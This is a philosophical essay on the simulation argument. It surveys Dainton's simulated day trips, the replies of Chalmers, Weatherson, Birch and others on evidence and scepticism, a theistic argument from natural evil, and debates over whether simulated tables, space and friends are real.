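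Builes raises a further complication for day trips because they lie in the future. The indifference principle covers people within one possible world. Philosophers who believe that only the present exists can say, on one reading of "possible world", that a world contains only the people who exist at one time. The principle would then not require you to be indifferent between being a resident of 2002 and being a traveller in the year 50,000. If ten billion people each spend one day of an eighty-year life in a simulated 2002, only about 340,000 are there at any moment. Their simulated days outnumber the real days of 2002 only when we add them up over about 220 generations.

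### Real tables and holographic zebras

Weatherson also questions whether simulated people have the same evidence as we do. Externalists about evidence, such as Timothy Williamson, think that someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if the two experiences feel the same. On this view, we can see tables and beer mugs, which simulated people can't. They wouldn't notice that anything was missing, but Weatherson denies that this makes us equally unable to tell what evidence we have. He compares this to drinking. After four martinis he can't tell that his abilities are worse than they were after two, but it doesn't follow that after two he can't tell that it is safe to walk down steep steps.

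Chalmers replies with an example. Suppose you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms, and you are looking at a real one. You should still be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram, because what you know about zoos outweighs any evidence that the real zebra provides. Another example resembles Dainton's dream drug. A reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have unknowingly received a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. You seem to see a cat. Even if you did not receive the drug, you should be only 50 per cent confident that the cat is there.

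These examples show that knowing the proportions can undermine even genuine perception. Chalmers points out that most externalists can accept this. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, an exception, would allow that you might still know you were seeing a zebra, but even she would call the belief unreasonable. However, the visitor to the zoo knows how common the holograms are, while we have only forecasts about day trips, so our reason for doubt can't be stronger than our confidence in those forecasts. Weatherson concludes only that someone who is very confident of being human breaks no rule of reasoning.

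Hard simulations weaken one form of his objection. Following W. V. Quine, he suggests that our evidence might consist of what happens at our sense organs. Simulated people would then have different evidence from ours because they have no eyes. But a traveller on a couch has eyes, so you can't conclude from having eyes that you aren't travelling. The traveller's eyes are only missing the right light, and the traveller, like the drinker after four martinis, is temporarily unable to tell the difference.

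In *The Simulation Argument: Reply to Weatherson* (2005), Bostrom responded to the points about externalism and artificial categories. Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, published the same year, objects more generally that indifference principles confuse risk with uncertainty. We know the chances when we roll a fair die, but we can't work out chances from not knowing who we are. Weatherson would allow a range of probabilities in place of an exact figure. Builes replies that most ranges are just as arbitrary as most figures. The least arbitrary is the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent, but someone who adopted it in one of two identical rooms couldn't be more confident that two and two make four than that they are in the first room.

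### Can simulated people trust their science?

A visitor can learn about holograms from the zoo's staff or records, but we have to learn about simulation technology from within a world that may itself be simulated. Fabien Besnard and Jonathan Birch have each argued that this undermines the simulation argument, because a simulated person's evidence about computing power may not apply to computers outside the simulation.

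Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism* (2013), argues that Bostrom is inconsistent about what we should doubt. Bostrom's argument assumes that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computing but poor evidence about whether we have flesh-and-blood bodies, even though we learned about both by observing the same world.

Chalmers answers with a dilemma in which we are probably in a simulation whether or not our evidence about computing power is badly misleading. If it is, a simulation is the most likely explanation, and if it isn't, the original argument succeeds. Birch rejects a similar dilemma in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, an online discussion of his paper. He says that if I assume my evidence is accurate, I make it much less likely that I am simulated, and can no longer treat myself as a random member of a mostly simulated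 population. This seems a good reply. The first half of the dilemma is also open to doubt, because scientists could be wrong about what computers will be able to do. Chalmers accepts that simulations might need too much computing power, and that the argument could lead to scepticism about some scientific knowledge.

Hard simulations need far less computing power, and the dream drug needs none. But Dainton still relies on evidence about brains, which a simulation could fake. How much this matters depends on the trip. Designers of a history lesson set in 2002 would want to get the science of the time right, so a pupil's beliefs about brains would be mostly true. But an adventure in an invented past might contain invented neuroscience. Doubting the date while trusting the science is also less strange than doubting that one has a body, since people waking from an anaesthetic can be unsure what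 day it is without doubting their scientific beliefs.

### A theist's reason to suspect lesser designers

Dainton has one argument that we are in a simulation that doesn't depend on how many simulations there are, though it will persuade only people who believe in God. Theists often explain murder and war as consequences of human freedom, but this doesn't explain natural evils such as earthquakes and disease. In *Innocence Lost* he suggests that these could also result from free choices, if some future person who was "not very moral" set up our virtual world. God would then not be directly responsible for them, and the universe as a whole could contain proportionally much less pointless suffering than our part of it.

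Dainton develops the idea in the 2018 paper, noting that humans have one copy of a tumour-suppressing gene and elephants have twenty. He asks whether an all-powerful God couldn't have protected children as well as elephants. A careless or indifferent designer would explain the difference. A theist who finds no better explanation should therefore conclude that we almost certainly live in a simulation, even if they would otherwise expect our descendants to make few or no simulations.

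Suppose a theist first thinks it a thousand times likelier that God made our world directly than that lesser beings did. If they also think lesser beings would be a million times as likely as God to make a world with this much suffering, they should conclude that lesser beings are a thousand times likelier to have made ours. Suffering doesn't give someone who doesn't believe in God the same reason to think lesser beings made our world, because unguided nature would explain the suffering just as well.

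The argument also supports a different kind of simulation from those Dainton counts. Travellers to 2002 visit a copy of a real year, and if the copy is accurate, the real 2002 also had cancer and earthquakes. The theist therefore needs a simulated world whose evils are not copied from a real one. Dainton accepts that the underlying reality must contain far less natural evil than ours, and leaves open whether its laws of nature would have to differ.

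Theists can explain natural evils in other ways. Alvin Plantinga and C. S. Lewis suggested that Satan and other fallen spirits might be to blame. Dainton objects that science has left little room for demons, since we know that movements of the Earth's crust cause earthquakes. This objection works against demons who set off individual earthquakes, but Plantinga's idea is that demons corrupted the basic order of nature, which is compatible with geology. *Omission Theodicy* (2025) offers an explanation without hidden designers. It argues that allowing natural evils can be part of allowing freedom if free creatures could prevent those evils, or could have done so, whatever causes them. This avoids the metaphysics of simulation, which the paper regards as extravagant. But to explain animal suffering before humans existed, it would need other free creatures.

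Christophe Facal (2024) takes the same suffering as evidence that we are not in a simulation. He argues that moral concern has tended to extend to more and more beings, so people able to simulate us would probably care about us too and wouldn't make a world like this one. That is a reason to doubt that anyone designed our world, but Dainton's theist already believes that someone did and has to choose between God and a morally worse designer.

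Some theists say they needn't explain natural evil because they already have good enough reason to believe in God. In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, David Kyle Johnson (2011) argues that this commits them to a "very unpalatable position", that God did not design our universe and that it is most likely a computer simulation. In a blog post the following year, *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I*, he gives the simulation hypothesis an initial probability of 20 per cent. He lists five possible futures, only one of which contains simulated worlds, and treats them as equally likely. A different list would give a different figure, but he says his argument requires only that simulation is more likely than other sceptical possibilities, such as an evil demon.

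Dainton agrees that many theists will dislike the conclusion, at least at first. He says that whether they can accept it depends on how much natural evil troubles them and what alternatives they have. He also considers whether the solution undermines itself by removing the grounds for believing in God, and thinks most of them survive. Arguments that there must be a first cause, or that morality needs a divine basis, don't depend on which level of reality we occupy, and God could still reveal himself to people in a virtual world. There is a precedent in Basilides, a 2nd-century Christian teacher, who held that lesser powers had made our world and that it was the lowest of 365 heavens.

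Scripture is harder to accommodate. Dainton suggests that the events of the Bible could have happened both in the underlying reality and in our copy of it, except where they involve natural evils that don't exist in the underlying reality. This is a large exception for Christians, because sickness is a natural evil and the Gospels repeatedly describe Jesus healing the sick.

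## How much of what we believe would be false in a simulation?

Someone who thinks they may be in a simulation still has to work out which of their beliefs would be false if they were. Dainton thinks the answer distinguishes this doubt, which he calls simulation scepticism, from older kinds of philosophical doubt.

The ancient Greek sceptics argued that because our senses can deceive us, we are never justified in believing that the world is as it seems. On the reading that Dainton follows, it never occurred to them that there might be no world at all. To think that, they would have needed to see consciousness as self-contained, able to carry on unchanged whatever lay outside it. Descartes was the first to set out this view clearly. He reasoned that if a malicious demon could be producing all his experience, he couldn't be certain that the physical world existed.

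In his sceptical argument, Dainton assumes that the physical world exists and is much as our experience suggests, with brains, computers and a 21st century. Given certain assumptions about the future, your present experience is then likely to be a hallucination. Someone on a simulated day trip to 2002 could be right about who was prime minister and what bread cost, and be wrong mainly in believing that they were living in 2002.

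Simulation scepticism is therefore less radical than Descartes's doubt, and evidence can strengthen or weaken it. If neuroscientists showed that no implant or drug could produce a stable false world, we would have less reason for the doubt, whereas no discovery could count against Descartes's demon. Dainton thinks this also makes simulation scepticism more threatening. Following Hume, he says that Cartesian scepticism is hard to refute but also hard to take seriously, while simulation scepticism follows from things we already believe. But anyone who rejects the forecasts it relies on can dismiss it, as Godfrey-Smith does.

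The doubt is not quite as new as Dainton suggests. Before Descartes introduced the demon, he asked how he knew that he wasn't dreaming, and that doubt also allows for a physical world, since dreamers have beds and bodies. Dainton adds a reason to think that convincing false experience could be more common than accurate experience.

For Dainton, the innocence in the title *Innocence Lost* was our ability to believe that only the most radical sceptical possibilities stood between us and the world. People could admit that the demon was possible and then forget about him. They can't forget a doubt that follows from ordinary expectations about technology, and Dainton suspects that technologically advanced beings everywhere have to live with it. But people who have never had this doubt may still be simulated. If simulated trips to the past become popular, that may be true of most people who seem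 to be living in 1900.

### A conversation in a kitchen

How much a simulated person gets wrong depends on the kind of simulation. Take the belief "I am talking to a friend in my kitchen". On Dainton's distinctions, its parts fare differently:

| Simulation | "I am talking" | "to a friend" | "in my kitchen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual and passive | False: a script fixes both the words and the decision to say them | False: nobody else is there | False: the kitchen is only an appearance |
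| Individual and active | True: you choose your words | False: nobody else is there | False for Dainton, though this is open to dispute |
| Communal and active | True | True: the friend is conscious and hears you | True of a shared virtual kitchen |
| Day trip with replaced memories | True if the trip is active | False: you remember a friendship that never happened | False: your home is in another century |

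Some simulations complicate the first row because they are both scripted and driven by the subject's psychology, so they don't fit neatly on either side of Dainton's line between active and passive. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers asks how a machine could script a customer's whole life while leaving them with the feeling of making choices. One way is to control their brain, as in Dainton's passive simulations. Another is to scan the brain, run millions of trial simulations to see how it would react to different surroundings, and then play back the surroundings in which everything goes as the customer wanted. If the brain is deterministic, everything the customer says is fixed in advance, yet they still say it because of their own beliefs and wishes. Chalmers thinks they would arguably have as much free will as usual.

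Dainton compares anyone in an individual simulation to a person with a lasting, lifelike delusion, whose surroundings don't extend beyond their own consciousness. The comparison is plausible for a dream, but less so for a simulation run by a machine. If the machine records where you left your cup, you might go back expecting to find it by the sink and see it on the table instead. You would then have discovered, without anyone's help, a difference between how things seemed and how they were. In his later paper, Dainton says that a virtual table still exists when nobody is looking, because the machine's memory stores the information needed to produce the right experiences. He is discussing communal worlds, but a machine with one user could store the same information.

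The inhabitants of a communal virtual world can explore it together, compare findings and correct one another, so Dainton hesitates to call their experience hallucinatory. He borrows two terms from Immanuel Kant and calls such worlds "empirically real" but "transcendentally ideal". Kant held that objects in space are empirically real because we can investigate them and tell them apart from illusions. He also held that they are transcendentally ideal, meaning that they belong to the way things appear to us and not to things as they are in themselves. The comparison is loose, because Kant's claim covers everything anyone could perceive in space, including the simulators' own laboratory, while Dainton's simulators may live in an ordinary physical world.

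Day trips could be communal too. But even if the 340,000 or so travellers who are in 2002 at any moment in Dainton's smaller future all shared one simulated world of six billion people, only about one inhabitant in 18,000 would be a traveller. If software can't be conscious, only the travellers would feel anything, so any given person you met would almost certainly feel nothing unless the organisers had put travellers together.

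### Chalmers's case that simulated tables are real

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, goes further than Dainton. He argues that if you have always lived in a simulation and seem to be sitting at a table, you really are sitting at one. On his view, your ordinary beliefs are mostly true, but you are mistaken about what the world is ultimately made of.

He begins with three claims that we can't conclusively rule out:

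- Physics rests on computation, so that there is a level of bits beneath quarks and electrons.
- Beings outside our space and time created our universe.
- Our minds lie outside physical space and exchange signals with our bodies, much as Descartes believed.

None of these three claims would show that there are no tables. If physicists found bits beneath quarks, they would learn something about what tables are made of. Many people believe in a creator without doubting that they have hands. All three claims could also be true together, and the creators could have designed the computation to simulate a world. Chalmers argues that always having lived in a simulation would amount to exactly this combination, with your mind receiving its inputs from a designed computation and sending its outputs back to it. If tables would exist under the combined claim, they would also exist in the simulation.

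Chalmers argues that any computation detailed enough to track every particle could turn out to be what underlies physics. If we discovered such a computation beneath our own physics, we wouldn't decide that tables were unreal just because we learned what kind of hardware ran it or that somebody had built it as a simulation. This is his reply to the obvious objection that a simulation of something is not the thing itself. He doesn't assume that it always is. The computation must also be connected to our experience in the right way, so one that runs with nobody connected to it is merely a simulation.

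To an outside observer, a simulated person may still seem badly deluded, because they believe they are walking in the sun while their brain is in a dark laboratory. Chalmers replies that the person isn't in the dark just because their brain is. If Descartes was right about souls, an angel who saw that your soul was getting no sunlight would be wrong to conclude that you were indoors. Words also get their meaning from the things we use them for. Someone who has only ever dealt with digital kitchens means a digital kitchen by "kitchen", so when they are in one and believe they are in a kitchen, their belief is true.

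Chalmers thinks the word "friend" is different because it keeps its ordinary meaning inside a simulation, so your friend has to be a conscious being. The people you meet are conscious if each is connected to a real mind, or if computation is enough for consciousness. If neither is true, your belief that you have a friend is false, even though your kitchen exists.

### Short visits

All this applies to people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation, but Chalmers reaches a different verdict about someone who entered one recently. Suppose that yesterday, without your noticing, someone connected you to a simulation in which you fly to Las Vegas and gamble. You believe that you are in a casino in Las Vegas, but you are in a laboratory. Your belief is false because you learned what "Las Vegas" means in the outside world, so you are thinking of the real city. Your beliefs about where you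 were born and what the oceans contain are still true. Chalmers considers this kind of case again in his later book *Reality+*, in a passage quoted in Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, where he imagines that simulators have moved him into "a temporary simulated duplicate".

Dainton also considers a person created a moment ago, with false memories, in an equally new simulation. This person has no earlier life for their words to refer to. Their beliefs about their present surroundings are therefore mostly true, and their beliefs about the past are mostly false.

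Dainton's day traveller seems to combine the errors of both cases. The traveller has false memories, like the newly created person, and so is wrong about the past. The traveller also has a real life elsewhere, like the gambler. If that life, or the historical records behind the false memories, determines what "kitchen" refers to, the traveller is wrong about the present as well.

One could reply that replacing someone's memories and character ends one person and starts another. The new person would have no earlier life, so their kitchen would be real to them in Chalmers's sense. Dainton notes that some theories of personal identity imply that nobody survives such a change. But his own theory bases identity on continuity of consciousness, which allows the traveller and the person in the kitchen to be the same person, so he can't easily give this reply.

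Chalmers also replies that supposing you entered a simulation recently is more complicated than supposing that a single world explains all your experience, because it requires one explanation for your past experience and another for your present experience. This is a reasonable way to dismiss a possibility for which there is no evidence, but it is much weaker when you have independent reason to think that such switches happen. Dreaming also requires a separate explanation from waking, and nobody concludes that people don't dream. Dainton's forecasts, if we accept them, would give us independent reason to expect switches into simulations. So Chalmers's argument reassures people who fear that they have always lived in a simulation, but does little for those who fear that they are in one temporarily.

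### Does a computer contain space?

Dainton doesn't fully accept the argument for lifelong simulations either. In his 2012 article on singularities and simulations, as Chalmers reports it, he objects that computational structure alone doesn't produce a properly spatial universe. The underlying processes would also have to be in the right spatial arrangement. A computer might store the data for your table and chair in any two places in its memory, however far apart they seem to you. If the simulation contains no real space, your belief that the chair is beside the table is false.

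Chalmers calls this the best way to resist his argument. He accepts that we may have a concept of space as a set of basic relations that a simulation would lack. But he doubts that our own universe contains space of that kind. It might have if Newton had been right, but relativity and quantum mechanics both suggest otherwise. We still say that space exists, but we now apply the word to whatever plays the role of space in our theories and produces our spatial experience, and something in a simulation could play the same role.

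He offers further support in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* with a thought experiment by his former student Brad Thompson. Everything on Doubled Earth, including the people, is twice as large as it is here. When a resident looks at a post that we would call two metres tall, their experience is the same as ours when we look at a one-metre post. It seems wrong to say that everyone there has a lifelong illusion about size.

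These points count against absolute sizes and Newton's picture of space, but they don't clearly show that anything which plays the role of space is space. Doubled Earth still has its posts and people laid out in space. In relativity, lengths depend on how the observer is moving, but all observers agree on the interval between two events. A defender of Dainton could say that this interval is a real geometrical relation, and that positions in a computer's memory don't stand in it. Chalmers's better evidence may be that some physicists think space emerges from something that isn't spatial. If they are right, Dainton's requirement would mean that our universe has no space, even if nobody is simulating it.

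Dainton's later position is closer to Chalmers's than this dispute suggests. In the 2018 paper, Dainton says that people in long-lasting communal software worlds aren't deceived in believing that they live in a world, even if it isn't physical in the way they suppose. He describes a virtual table as a set of dispositions to produce certain experiences in the inhabitants, while Chalmers describes it as a structure of bits that causes those experiences. Both would say that two people in the same virtual room can correctly agree that there is a table in it.

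### Friends without minds and grass without colour

Summers and Arvan argue that simulations would deceive us much more if panpsychism or panqualityism is true. They have already argued that the only way to live in a simulation may then be as a biological brain connected to a digital one. For all you know, yours is the only brain connected. If so, the other people and animals would feel nothing, and your beliefs about their thoughts and suffering would be false. You would probably also be wrong about most of your moral duties, since it is hard to see how you could owe anything to beings without consciousness.

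If panqualityism is true, we would also be mistaken about colour in a simulation. On this view, grass has a quality of greenness besides the way it reflects light, and seeing grass accurately means perceiving that quality. Digital grass might lack it, in which case the simulation would make our brains experience green when nothing in front of us was green.

Chalmers could reply that in a simulation "green" has always referred to whatever digital feature causes the experience of green. Summers and Arvan answer that Chalmers is "half-right and half-wrong", because such words have two readings. Your belief that the grass is green is true if "green" refers to a feature of the simulation's structure, but false if it refers to the quality you are aware of when you look at grass.

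The point about colour depends on a contested theory. If unsimulated grass also lacks the quality that theory attributes to it, living in a simulation doesn't add a mistake. The point about other minds is more worrying, but Chalmers has largely conceded it by requiring that friends be conscious. It also depends on how many brains are connected to the simulation. In a communal simulation like the one in *The Matrix*, most of the people you meet have minds even if panpsychism is true.

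### How to live if you might be simulated

In *How to Live in a Simulation* (2001), as Dainton quotes it, the economist Robin Hanson advises people who might be simulated to care less about others and live more for today. He also suggests that they try to take part in pivotal events, be entertaining, and keep any famous people nearby happy and interested in them. Dainton thinks the aim is to stop the simulators from ending the simulated world. He doubts that anyone could follow all this advice at once, and thinks someone who tried might become so obnoxious that the end came sooner.

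His serious objection is that we don't know enough to act on. Even if we knew how likely we were to be simulated, we would still need to know what kind of simulation we were in and what its makers wanted. Until then, he thinks it best to carry on much as we otherwise would. He agrees with Bostrom that the best way to learn how any creators have set up our world is to study the world we see, using ordinary methods.

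This is sensible if we are as ignorant as he says, but his own argument relies on guesses about why people would make simulations. If many of the simulated days that resemble ours are day trips, that affects what we should do. Suppose you are 49 per cent confident that you are on one, and you have a dental appointment. The drill will hurt today either way, but you will benefit from healthy teeth next year only if you are not on a trip. You should therefore give that benefit about half its usual weight, which is a reason to live more for today, as Hanson says. His advice about pleasing the simulators matters less on a day trip, because you wake up in your own life when it ends. And if you chose the trip to find out what an ordinary day in 2002 was like, you have a reason to behave normally.

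Simulation scepticism can also be consoling. Dainton suggests that people who regret the results of their actions may be cheered by the thought that those results aren't real. But their achievements and closest relationships might not be real either. Some people would be glad to learn that they really live in a later century, with its wonders. Dainton warns that only a hard simulation offers this prospect, and that on waking they might find that their personality had been simulated along with their surroundings. Their real circumstances might be poor too, since many users will enter simulations because they are dissatisfied with their lives.

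Descartes's demon gives everyone equal reason for doubt, but simulation scepticism gives more reason to people with unusually interesting lives. Dainton expects most people's behaviour to change little, but he worries about the effect on future political leaders. A president who decided that a war was probably part of a simulation run to teach history, and that the soldiers were only background figures, would have less reason to end it.
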